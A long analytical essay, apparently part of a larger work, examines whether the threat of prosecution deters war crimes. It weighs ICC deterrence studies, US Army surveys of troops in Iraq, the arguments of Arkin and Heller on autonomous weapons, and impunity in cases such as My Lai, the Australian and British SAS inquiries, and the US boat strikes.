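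The best evidence that commanders fear prosecution comes from individual cases. Jo and Simmons cite a report that fear of the International Criminal Court contributed directly to the demobilisation of Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader. Colombia's two main rebel groups wrote internal documents assessing their chances of prosecution. These cases show, as the statistics can't, that some commanders think about the court, but not how many others thought about it and carried on.

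Appel's *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (2018) also argues that the court deters governments, by imposing various burdens on them throughout its investigations. This explanation is more plausible than one that depends on convictions, but it raises the same problem about which states choose to join.

### Rebels, and threats that backfire

The results for rebel groups are weaker, and they have shrunk with each version of the study. In the draft that the sceptics criticised, the prosecutor's actions reduced rebel killings of civilians by an estimated 30 per cent. In the published article, the estimate was about 17 per cent. Michael Broache, a political scientist at the University of Tampa, then found duplicate observations in the data, and Jo and Simmons (2017) issued a correction. The corrected coefficient implies a reduction of about 11 per cent and is only marginally significant.

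The correction also changed the result for ratification's effect on rebels. Jo and Simmons had originally found no effect, but in the corrected figures rebels killed about 70 per cent more civilians in states that had ratified. They say this runs against their theory. The results for governments did not change.

Some critics had predicted that prosecution could make wars worse. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla's *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (2026) cites Alyssa Prorok's finding that active involvement by the International Criminal Court can give leaders a reason to keep fighting, since peace would expose them to arrest. It also cites Julian Ku and Jide Nzelibe, who point out that men who lose power in such wars are often killed, so the prospect of prison adds little to what they already fear. Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025) describes a trade-off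 between preventing atrocities and making peace.

Jo and Simmons reply that critics contradict themselves, since a court too weak to deter anyone should also be too weak to prolong a war. I don't think this reply works, because the two effects concern people in different positions. A leader who hasn't yet committed a crime may see a warrant as a remote possibility, while one already under a warrant knows he will face arrest if he gives up power.

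*Without an army* (2023), an article in the Journal of Peace Research, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about people in that position. It reports that the court's indictments reduced atrocities by the indicted men's armed groups, even though the court has struggled to convict. It attributes this partly to what it calls assurance. In the theory of threats, the word usually means convincing someone that he will be better off if he stops. Without assurance, he has no reason to stop, because he expects to suffer either way.

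### A sudden fall in Venezuela

Alleyne and Morales-Arilla test a similar idea on Venezuela's police and soldiers, in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In September 2018 six countries asked the court's prosecutor to investigate killings by Nicolás Maduro's government. In December 2020 the prosecutor concluded that crimes against humanity had probably taken place. The researchers looked for a sudden change in the weekly number of killings at each date, using a database of 14,590 killings by the security forces between 2016 and 2024.

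This design has an advantage over comparing countries. A government's character, its recruits and its soldiers' consciences change slowly, so they can't easily explain a sudden change within a few weeks. After the 2018 request, killings by forces under the president's command fell by about 32 per cent, from roughly 36 a week to 25. Killings by local forces did not change significantly after the request, and neither did killings by national forces after the 2020 finding.

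Alleyne and Morales-Arilla think the threat of prosecution worked while the government could still hope to avoid it by killing fewer people. By late 2020, after the government had crushed a serious challenge to its rule, its leaders had concluded that only staying in power would protect them, so they had nothing to gain from more restraint.

The first half of this account has better support than the second. The fall in 2018 is statistically significant, but it could be anything from about 2 to 21 fewer killings a week. By December 2020 national forces were killing only about seven people a week, so another fall of a third would have meant about two fewer deaths a week, which the margin of error was too wide to detect. The court may have had no effect in 2020, or the same proportional effect as before. The comparison with local forces in 2018 has the same weakness, because they were killing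 fewer than three people a week.

It is also unclear who feared prosecution. Maduro and his ministers may have ordered restraint, or individual officers may have begun to worry about their own liability. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla allow for both. The difference matters for autonomous weapons. A president who fears prosecution in The Hague can order engineers to restrict a fleet of drones just as he can order police to hold back. But if officers decided on their own to stop shooting, replacing them with drones would remove that restraint.

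### What a better test would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of a soldier's own fear of punishment. That effect is mixed with those of leadership and recruitment in Sierra Leone, and with politics among the states that joined the court. The Venezuelan study comes closest, but a request from six governments also threatened Maduro with isolation, so the fear of prison is hard to separate from the fear of losing allies.

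A better test would change only the chance of punishment. Suppose an army planned to attach independent investigators to all its brigades but at first had enough for only half, which it chose by lot. The commanders, recruits and training would be much the same in both halves. If hospitals and local officials then recorded fewer unlawful killings around the brigades with investigators, the most likely reason would be fear of getting caught. The evidence would be even stronger if the difference appeared only in daylight or in front of witnesses, because conscience should also restrain soldiers when nobody can see them.

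No study has compared soldiers who can be punished with machines bound by programmed rules in the same task. The research on armies compares people with other people, so it can't show whether a disciplined platoon kills fewer civilians than a well-programmed gun would. Researchers could put both at a simulated checkpoint, send the same cars towards them and count the wrongful shots. This would show which is better at recognising civilians whose car has bad brakes, but much less about deterrence, because soldiers in a simulator know they won't go to prison for what they do there.

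## How anger, fear and grief weaken restraint in combat

The threat of prison can restrain a soldier only if she thinks of it before she fires. Becker's model assumes that she does, and that she weighs it against what she stands to gain. Critics of deterrence argue that soldiers in combat are in no state to weigh anything.

### What combat does to the calculation

The soldier who was thinking of shooting a prisoner faced an expected sanction of one year in prison. Suppose the prisoner planted the bomb that killed her friend an hour ago. The law and her chances of getting caught are the same, but anger makes her want to kill the prisoner more than she did yesterday, and a trial that might begin next year seems remote. If she gives the trial a tenth of the weight she would give it at home, it restrains her no more than the five weeks she would face if her commander had hidden the evidence.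 She may also not think of the trial at all, and then the length of the sentence makes no difference.

Exhaustion probably weakens restraint further. Soldiers the Army surveyed in Iraq in 2007 averaged 5.6 hours of sleep a day, according to U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008). Psychologists have linked lack of sleep to being less able to notice that a decision is a moral one, although in at least one study tired people took longer to decide but chose no worse.

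At a checkpoint, a soldier's fear of prison competes with her fear of death. The fear of death mostly pushes her towards mistakes, which the law treats far more leniently than the crimes that anger and grief encourage.

### The survey of American troops in Iraq

Tyler's evidence that deterrence fails for crimes committed in the heat of the moment came from civilians. The best-known evidence on soldiers comes from the teams of mental health specialists that the US Army sent to Iraq. In 2006, the fourth team was the first to ask troops how they treated civilians, at the request of the commander there. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) reports the results. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October and also held focus groups, according to the Army's announcement, Harben (2007), *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings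 Released*.

About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, which the team defined as damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as soldiers with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, also lists the team's finding that violations rose with combat experience, particularly the loss of a team member. The finding about loss is the closest the survey came to measuring the effect of grief.

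According to the same list, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. These figures include people who chose the middle option on a five-point scale as well as those who disagreed.

A later paper, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), gives a different figure. It found that 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44 per cent, had said they would report the killing of an innocent person, and 56 per cent had not. The difference is unlikely to be a misprint, because the two sources differ by about as much on damage to property, which 43 per cent of soldiers would report according to one and 31 per cent according to the other. Neither source explains the gap. The safest reading is that roughly half of the soldiers would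 not commit themselves to reporting such a killing.

That looks bad for deterrence, since a court often learns of a killing only if a comrade reports it. But if 44 per cent really would report, and three comrades who saw a killing decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.56³, or about 82 per cent. The real chance is probably much lower, because ticking a box is easier than reporting a comrade, and members of one squad are likely to think alike. U.S. Army Medical Command remarked that reporting a comrade almost certainly runs counter to the bonds that troops form on deployment. Morale was higher in 2007 than in 2006, and soldiers were somewhat less willing to report a killing.

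The survey also has limits that people who quote the 10 per cent figure seldom mention:

- The specialists wrote the ethics questions for the occasion, and nobody had tested how well they measured behaviour.
- Local medical staff and commanders picked the soldiers on practical grounds, not at random, and mostly from combat units.
- Soldiers judged for themselves whether a kick had been "necessary", and some may have hidden what they did, even on an anonymous form.
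- None of the questions about behaviour asked whether the soldier had unlawfully killed anyone.

The last limit matters most here because the survey links anger to kicks and broken property, not to murder. Extending the link to murder is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The Army's leaders interpreted the results more favorably. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the acting Surgeon General called anger a normal reaction to seeing friends killed. She said the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and she credited leadership and training. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone.

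### Whether anger is the cause

Soldiers who spend more time outside the base meet more civilians, see more of their friends get hurt and probably get angrier, so anger might accompany mistreatment without causing it. U.S. Army Medical Command checked part of this in 2007 by controlling for hours spent outside the base. Among junior male soldiers, about 19 per cent of those with signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with about 10 per cent of the others.

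Warner and colleagues studied 421 soldiers from one brigade. When they also accounted for how much combat each soldier had seen, post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted mistreatment, but combat still did. Each point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of mistreating someone by about 7 per cent. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, which would roughly double the odds (1.07¹¹ ≈ 2.1).

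However, only 28 of the 421 had mistreated anyone, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the disorder. Warner and colleagues mention veterans' accounts of uncontrollable rage after losing a close team member, so anger may well connect combat with mistreatment, but the study didn't measure anger.

The study mainly examined training, and its results suggest that soldiers can control themselves in combat. Partway through a 15-month deployment, officers showed their troops scenes from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed them for 60 to 90 minutes. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of a sample from the brigade said that they had damaged property unnecessarily. About three months afterwards, although combat had not become any milder, the figure in a new sample was 5 per cent, and the share willing to report the killing of an innocent noncombatant had risen from 42 to 64 per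 cent.

The improvement may partly have other causes. There was no comparison group without the training, and soldiers who had just heard the right answers from their officers may simply have repeated them. The Army's 2007 survey also found less unethical behaviour in the last four months of deployments, and the second sample answered shortly before that period or at its start.

If the training worked, it did so without any change in the law. It may have strengthened the soldiers' consciences. It may also have deterred them by making them expect their comrades to report them.

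### A machine that can wait

Arkin concludes from evidence of this kind that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in combat, even after training. He thinks robots could eventually do better, and has designed software for the purpose. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it cannot identify something. Its designers can leave out anger and frustration. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that such a machine could take risks to protect civilians, which soldiers learn to do but sometimes fail to.

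At the checkpoint, a gun on a mount could let the car reach the barrier and check the driver again. If the car held a bomb and nobody was behind the gun, the army would lose only the gun. But if there was a queue of families or a barracks behind it, waiting would risk lives, and the programmers would have to decide how long the machine may wait. They would face the same choice as the soldier, but could make it calmly and with time to check their reasoning.

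Arkin also suggests that robots serving alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations. This would make punishment more certain for the soldiers, and the evidence for deterrence is strongest for certainty of punishment. Unlike a soldier, a robot would not stay silent to protect friends in the platoon, although a commander may still control what happens to its recordings.

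Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". One problem he lists is recognising people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. He supports a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet international standards.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and reliably does what he intends. Real soldiers fall short of this because of cognitive biases, physiological limits, the constraints of their situation, negative emotions and social biases. Since emotion is only one of these causes, a calm and decent soldier may still think she sees a rifle because she expects one, miss a white flag at dusk because her eyes are tired, or defer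 to a sergeant who has misjudged a threat.

Heller believes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever will. He may be right, but he compares real soldiers with the machines he expects in the future. A weapon that always perceives correctly is imaginary, like the idealised soldier he criticises.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's own systems recorded that the plane was climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them.

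Arkin attributes the disaster partly to "scenario fulfilment", a tendency of people under stress to use new information only in ways that fit what they already believe. Men who expect an attack will read an ambiguous signal as part of one, and may distort or neglect a signal that contradicts it. People can make this mistake without being angry. Fear of a court-martial would have done little to prevent the disaster, because sailors who believe they are about to die think it is their duty to fire.

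The case supports Arkin on one important point, because the equipment recorded the climb correctly and people misread it. It is weaker evidence that a machine should have made the decision. Software in charge of the missiles would have needed a rule for when an unidentified aircraft that doesn't answer warnings becomes a target. If its designers had given altitude too little weight, it could have fired despite the climb, as the crew did. Arkin claims that robots "need not be vulnerable" to this kind of error, but designers would still have to build a robot that avoids it.

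### Killing without anger

Arkin's own paper supports a serious objection to his argument. It lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, taken from a book by Hugo Slim. Besides revenge and recklessness, they include wiping out an ethnic group, forcing a population to comply, looting, making up for military weakness and killing people who might become fighters later. Leaders can calmly plan killings for any of these last five reasons.

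Arkin answers that such ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but a weapon that feels no hatred can still destroy a village if somebody enters the village as the target. Heller himself insists that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out the targeting rules that people have given them. If so, a machine's lack of anger protects civilians from the rage of the soldiers it replaces, but not from the plans of whoever programs and launches it. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, according to the Ukrainian account, operators chose the petrol station before the drone took off, so the drone's lack of anger did not protect the people there.

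How many civilians would be saved by replacing soldiers with machines that feel no emotion depends on how many are killed by enraged or frightened soldiers and how many die in planned attacks. Arkin gives no figures for either. If most die in planned attacks, the change would prevent only a small part of the killing, and might remove people who would have refused to take part.

Calm can also weaken restraint. Arkin cites the historian Joanna Bourke, who argues that technology helps combatants keep an emotional distance from their victims, and Dave Grossman, who writes that people who kill at very long range can pretend they are not killing human beings. Arkin sees this as a reason to build restraint into the technology. But it suggests that someone who feels no rage towards the people he kills may also feel no reluctance to kill them. While a drone pilot watches the video, the person who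 launches an autonomous weapon may never see whom it hit.

Reluctance to kill may be common. Arkin repeats S. L. A. Marshall's famous claim from the Second World War that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his numbers. Arkin presents the claim as evidence that it is hard to turn people into fighters. If it is even partly true, though, many soldiers also held back when the law allowed them to shoot, and an army that replaced them with machines would lose that restraint.

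### Pity

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that machines cannot feel compassion. Heller replies that the law of armed conflict doesn't depend on compassion. Suppose a soldier has an enemy army cook in her sights as he carries soup across a yard. The law generally allows her to shoot him because he is a member of the enemy's armed forces. If she spares him out of pity, she does more than the law requires, and a machine that shot him would break no rule. Heller is right about this, but a comparison of restraint should also count the fact that the soldier's pity kept the cook alive.

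He also argues that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. This could well be true, but it is very hard to check. Kicking a prisoner may leave a bruise, a witness or a complaint, but a soldier's decision to lower her rifle usually leaves no trace. Surveys of misconduct therefore record abuse committed in anger but miss most of the abuse that compassion prevents. The questionnaire Warner and colleagues used is a partial exception. Before the training, 34 of 397 soldiers said they had seen a comrade mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so.

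Heller also argues that compassion can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones. A soldier who pities a wounded friend may vent his anger on the nearest villager, and an enemy scout whom a soldier spares may call in artillery on a crowded street. These harms are real, but they show only that pity is an imperfect guide, as is every programmed rule.

### Fear of prison and fear of death

People who expect fear of punishment to restrain a soldier are relying on her concern for herself, which Arkin considers a danger. Arkin is right when she is under threat, and they are right otherwise.

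Suppose that self-interest alone governs the soldier at the checkpoint. Let *q* be the chance that the car holds a bomb that will kill her unless she fires, and count her death as the loss of 40 years. Suppose also that shooting an innocent driver carries a 2 per cent chance of five years in prison, or 0.1 year on average, since an honest and reasonable mistake isn't murder. All these figures are invented. She does better for herself by firing when

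q × 40 > (1 − q) × 0.1

This holds whenever *q* is above about 0.25 per cent, so she would shoot even if only one such car in 400 carried a bomb. If prosecutors became so strict that a wrongful shot carried a 50 per cent chance of five years in prison, the threshold would rise to only about 6 per cent, and she would still kill about 16 innocent drivers for every bomber at that point. A soldier who holds her fire above that threshold does so because of her training, orders or conscience. A machine that is not programmed to protect itself has an advantage here.

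A disarmed prisoner, by contrast, can't hurt the soldier, so self-preservation gives her no reason to shoot him. Fear of prison gives her a reason not to, but anger works against that fear.

In 2007 the Army's team held focus groups with 53 soldiers in Iraq. One complained that in a split-second decision soldiers now hesitate "because they're worried about going to jail". He said that a man he knew had fired at a car bomb, and that some other soldiers would not have. These accounts come from a handful of soldiers and are partly second-hand, but they are direct evidence that the threat of punishment can affect soldiers even in the middle of a fight.

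Another soldier told U.S. Army Medical Command's interviewers that he had nearly shot a man who kept walking towards him at a checkpoint. The soldier kept shouting a word that he thought meant "stop", but he learned later that it meant "slow down". Fear of jail might have made him wait another second, but he could not have understood why the man kept coming without knowing what the word meant.

An army can also remove a soldier's fear of death by having him operate his weapon remotely. An operator who controls a checkpoint gun from a bunker many miles away can wait for a second look as safely as Arkin's robot could, and a court-martial can still question him afterwards. Remote control requires a radio link, though, which an enemy can jam. It also doesn't guarantee care. Arkin cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, although the crews were in no danger.

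## Impunity and cover-up in war crimes cases

A soldier calm enough to think about prison will also think about how likely she is to go there. Becker's formula for the expected sanction uses a single number for that likelihood, but seven things must happen before a soldier serves a prison sentence for an unlawful killing. Someone must see the killing or find traces of it, and someone must report it. Investigators must examine it properly, prosecutors must bring charges, and a court must convict. The court must then impose a prison sentence, and the government must make the offender serve it.

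A case can be unlikely to get through all seven of these stages even if it is likely to get through each one. If its chance at each stage is 80 per cent, its chance of getting through all seven is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. With a 70 per cent chance at each stage the result is 8 per cent, and with 50 per cent it is less than 1 per cent. The chances also tend to rise and fall together. A clear photograph can get a case through several stages, and a commander who wants to cover up a killing can obstruct several at once.

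### American cases in Iraq and Afghanistan

Journalists have collected the best figures. In 2024 the podcast *In the Dark* and The New Yorker published the largest known database of possible war crimes by American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) explains how the reporters compiled it. Since 1974 the Department of Defense has required each branch of the armed forces to keep a central collection of war crimes reports. When the reporters asked for these collections, the Navy replied that its collection "did not contain any records". The reporters then searched news archives, human rights reports, medical and legal journals, and papers on detainee abuse that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had obtained through litigation. They requested official records on the incidents they found, and repeatedly sued the military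 over four years to get them.

The reporters collected 781 cases with more than 1,800 alleged victims, all of which the military had investigated. They left out thefts and other nonviolent offences, as well as drone killings, which the authorities don't usually treat as crimes.

The database covers some of the seven stages, and the Army's 2006 survey in Iraq gives a rough figure for one more:

| Stage | Best available figure |
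|---|---|
| Someone sees the crime | None |
| Someone reports it | Roughly half of soldiers said they would report a killing |
| Investigators find a probable crime or unjustified force | 151 of 781 cases (19 per cent) |
| Prosecutors bring charges | None, because charging records are nearly impossible to obtain |
| A court convicts | 130 of 572 alleged perpetrators (23 per cent) |
| The offender gets a sentence of confinement | Fewer than one in five of the 572 |
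| The offender serves the sentence | None, but the median sentence was eight months |

If the other cases had as many suspects per case as the 151 did, someone under investigation had about a 4 per cent chance of conviction (0.19 × 0.23) and a slightly smaller chance of confinement. If only half of all crimes reach investigators, the chance of confinement falls to about 2 per cent.

The expected sanction for someone under investigation was therefore about 0.04 × 8 months, or roughly ten days. The imaginary soldier whose commander had hidden the evidence faced an expected five weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 151 cases include cruelty to prisoners as well as murder, and a median doesn't reflect how long the longest sentences were. A soldier planning a murder would have faced an expected sanction longer than ten days, but probably not much longer.

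The 4 per cent figure also counts every dismissed allegation as a real crime, and some must have been false. If investigators were right every time they dismissed a case, the conviction rate for real crimes would be closer to 23 per cent. But the dismissed cases make it hard to believe that they were always right. Returning soldiers confessed to health workers and job interviewers that they had murdered civilians or prisoners, and investigators ruled the claims unsubstantiated. Investigators also accepted the shooting of civilians who had driven distractedly or too fast towards checkpoints, though some of those shootings were presumably honest mistakes.

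Even 23 per cent is below Paternoster's threshold of about 30 per cent. The true rate may be lower. The military keeps records of convictions longer than records of dismissals and acquittals, so the cases the reporters missed probably ended without a conviction.

Commanders often punished their own troops without a conviction, though, by ordering extra duty, demoting them or reprimanding them. A soldier who cares about her rank has some reason to fear these penalties, but the decision rests with an officer whose own reputation may suffer if the case goes to trial. Commanders almost never seemed to face consequences for what their subordinates had done.

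In the case that prompted the database, murder charges against four marines ended in one conviction for negligent dereliction of duty. In November 2005 a roadside bomb killed a popular marine in Haditha, Iraq, and in the hours that followed his squad killed 24 Iraqi civilians. Three of the cases collapsed, and the squad leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge. A judge demoted him, a sentence his own lawyer compared to a parking ticket.

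Air strikes mostly escape this kind of scrutiny. The New York Times found that the military had dismissed many claims of civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan with little evaluation, and its reporters on the ground found hundreds of deaths that the Pentagon had not counted. Some records of allegations have disappeared. According to The Lever's *Is the Pentagon Hiding War Crimes*, government auditors learned that the command overseeing operations in Iraq and Syria could produce none for 2015.

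### My Lai and the brigade that investigated itself

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in and around My Lai, in South Vietnam. Many people saw the killings, including Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot. He landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers advancing on them, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting. He had the villagers flown out and reported the killings to his superiors the same day, and an order to stop the killing followed.

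The case then stalled at the third stage. The Army announced a victory, with 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. The colonel commanding the brigade investigated Thompson's complaint himself, although he had been flying over the area that morning, and concluded that about 20 civilians had died by accident. The massacre became public because Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress a year later, and the journalist Seymour Hersh published the story that November.

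The US Army eventually charged about two dozen men over the My Lai massacre, but a court-martial convicted only one, Lieutenant William Calley, who was sentenced to life in 1971 for murdering at least 22 villagers. Within days, President Nixon had him moved from a military prison to house arrest. The Army later cut his sentence to 20 years and then to 10, and he was free by the end of 1974. Many of the others involved had left the Army before the investigation began, so courts-martial could no longer try them.

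After My Lai, the Pentagon set up a secret task force on war crimes. According to Publishers Weekly's *How I Accidentally Wrote a Bestseller*, it was meant to ensure that an atrocity scandal never again caught the Army unprepared. The task force's files document more than 300 confirmed atrocities by American troops in Vietnam, most of which led to no prosecution. Arkin quotes a lawyer who compared the laws of war to the Ten Commandments ("they're there, but no one pays attention to them") when defending a general's decision not to hold a court-martial.

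Although the courts failed, Thompson's complaint probably saved lives that day, since the killing stopped. But it worked by appealing to officers to intervene, and neither he nor they needed to think that anyone would go to prison.

### Australia: charges after 14 years

In 2020 an official inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton found credible evidence that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, and recommended that police investigate 19 current or former soldiers. The government set up a special investigator's office for these cases. By April 2026 police had charged two men, and no court had convicted anyone of murder.

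The first, Oliver Schulz, pleaded not guilty to shooting an Afghan man in a wheat field in 2012, according to Mediafax's *Fost militar australian acuzat de comiterea a 5 crime de război*. The second is Ben Roberts-Smith, the country's most decorated living soldier, whom police arrested in April 2026 and charged with five counts of murder as a war crime. He insists that he never murdered anyone, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026). In 2023 the judge in a defamation case he had brought found, on the balance of probabilities, that he had taken part in four murders. A criminal conviction will require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

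If the charges against the Australian soldier Ben Roberts-Smith are true, the cover-up began at the scene of the killings. Prosecutors say he had a detainee shot and that someone put a radio next to the body to make the man look like a fighter. They also say he threw a grenade after another killing to make it look like combat, according to Meta.mk's *Пет обвиненија за убиство, австралискиот војник Бен Робертс-Смит се суди*, a Macedonian account of the BBC's reporting. They allege he ordered new soldiers to kill prisoners, a practice known as "blooding", which would also have given each recruit a reason to keep quiet.

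The special investigator's office, an independent body set up in 2021, was too late to collect evidence that a unit had failed to collect in 2012. Its head of investigations said his team could not enter Afghanistan and had no access to the crime scenes or the dead, no measurements, and no bullets or blood to analyse, according to 444's *Háborús bűncselekmény vádjával letartóztatták az ausztrál katonát, aki a legtöbb kitüntetést kapta* (2026).

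Investigators do have eyewitnesses. Several SAS soldiers testified against Roberts-Smith in the defamation case, and Nick McKenzie, one of the journalists he sued, said that some of them broke down afterwards. Journalists had investigated both men before the police charged them, and the historian Peter Stanley told the BBC that this was unlikely to be a coincidence, according to N1's *On je najodlikovaniji australski vojnik*. So soldiers in a small unit can overcome their loyalty and testify, but in Australia this took years and depended heavily on reporters.

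### Britain: reports that stopped at headquarters

Since 2023, a judge-led public inquiry in Britain has been examining claims that the SAS, the army's special forces regiment, killed 80 or more unarmed Afghans during raids between 2010 and 2013. Even without a witness, officers at headquarters had noticed something was wrong because the raiding parties' own reports listed more dead men than weapons. A former senior officer known as N1466 told the inquiry that in one raid nine men died and the soldiers found three weapons. Reports from My Lai had shown a similar mismatch, with 128 dead and three weapons.

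The law required commanders to report suspected murders to the military police. An officer known as N1466 accuses two successive directors of special forces of suppressing the evidence instead, according to TRT World's *UK ex-special forces chiefs accused of suppressing evidence of war crimes*. One director rejects the allegation and the other has not commented. *War Crimes Allegations Against SAS Dismissed in a Day* (Norton-Taylor, 2026) draws on newly released files to report that an early internal review dismissed the reports in a single day. Another officer's written statement that SAS soldiers had murdered prisoners was put in a safe at the headquarters of the navy's special forces.

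N1466 went to the military police only in 2015, four years after he first raised the alarm inside headquarters, and said he greatly regretted the delay. He said action in 2011 could have prevented later raids, including one in 2012 in which soldiers shot two parents in bed beside their small children.

The latest evidence concerns the police as well as the soldiers. In October, Overton (2026), in *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*, reported an investigator's allegation that senior officers obstructed the murder inquiry and kept key evidence from examination. Most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached have refused to answer questions, but investigators have uncovered 10,000 photographs from the raids, according to Overton (2026), in *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*. In November the inquiry's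 lead barrister said some photographs may be evidence of war crimes. They appear to show Afghans shot in their beds, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026).

The Ministry of Defence says it is fully committed to the inquiry. It has apologised for disclosing a further 97 million files more than three years after the inquiry began, and thinks about 1,200 of them might be relevant. According to The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*, former SAS soldiers call the inquiry a witch hunt. One of their commanders in Afghanistan objects that it judges soldiers by human rights law instead of the law of armed conflict. That objection has some merit for decisions in a firefight, but killing a prisoner is a crime under both, and the inquiry says it is not investigating split-second decisions.

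The public inquiry cannot convict anyone. Lawyers expect its report in 2028 at the earliest, at least 15 years after the last of these raids, and any prosecution would come after that.

### Pardons and promises of immunity

In the British and Australian cases, the obstacles lay mostly inside the armed forces. A head of government can also undo a prosecution that the armed forces have completed. In 2012 Clint Lorance, an American lieutenant in Afghanistan, ordered his platoon to fire on three men on a motorcycle, and two died. His own soldiers reported him and testified against him, and a court-martial sentenced him to 19 years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in November 2019, after he had served six years. On the same day, Trump pardoned Mathew Golsteyn, an army officer awaiting trial for murder.

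Two pardons barely change the risk of punishment for an ordinary soldier, who can't expect a president to hear of her case. They may affect witnesses more. Deterrence depends on soldiers testifying against their comrades, as Lorance's soldiers did, and after his pardon others could reasonably doubt that testifying is worthwhile.

A legal opinion can reassure people before they act, while a pardon can do so only if they expect one. In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats the government suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. About 70 missile strikes had killed at least 240 people by November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026). In the first attack, on September 2, a follow-up strike killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The admiral in charge told lawmakers that a military lawyer had judged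 the follow-up strike lawful and that nobody in the room had objected, according to NextShark's *Military lawyer's role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny*.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the government, wrote a secret memo on the strikes. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* dates it to September 5, 2025, three days after the survivors died. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which is suing to have the memo published, it reportedly also claims to protect everyone who ordered or carried out the strikes from future prosecution (Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'*). While the memo is secret, outsiders can't check what protection it offers or on what conditions.

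The government says the strikes are acts of war against terrorists. A White House official told MS NOW, in *Secret memo, public strikes*, that they comply fully with the law of armed conflict and that intelligence agencies had linked each boat to a designated terrorist organisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejects the accusations and said he would carry out the missions again, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Murder'*. Eugene Fidell, an expert on military law, answers that the United States is not at war in those waters, so the killings are homicides unless the crews had fired first, and there is no evidence that they did. Even in a war, attacking the shipwrecked is illegal, so the government's argument does little to excuse the second strike on September 2.

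In September 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its effective law on the boat strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The government claims presidential privilege over the memo. Diario Libre's *Un juez de EE. UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026) reported that in late October the judge gave the government 14 days to tell him who had read the memo and why. House Republicans blocked an attempt to impeach Hegseth by sending it to committee in a 211 to 204 vote, according to Kime's *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (2026).

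The memo does not bind the courts. But in 2009 the Obama administration promised not to prosecute CIA interrogators who had relied in good faith on similar opinions, and people involved in the boat strikes may expect the same. Trump could also pardon them in advance. A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, and Fidell thinks Virginia could in theory charge Hegseth if he planned strikes in the state but outside the Pentagon. But Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, considers a successful state prosecution "practically and politically extremely unlikely". A later administration could still prosecute anyone without a pardon. In *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, Maurer (2026), a retired military lawyer, discusses how such an administration might decide whom to charge.

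The government announces the boat strikes, so nobody had to discover them. The chance of getting caught hardly matters to people who act openly on orders from top leaders. But the chance that a future government will treat those orders as crimes could restrain them.

### Repairing the stages

Defenders of accountability can reply that these failures are the fault of bad institutions and don't count against fear of punishment itself. If punishment is rare because commanders investigate their own troops, a legislature can assign those investigations to someone else. This is a reasonable, if limited, reply, and some governments have acted on it. Since the end of 2023, specialist military prosecutors outside the chain of command have decided whether to charge American troops with murder. Most of the cases in the database predate that change.

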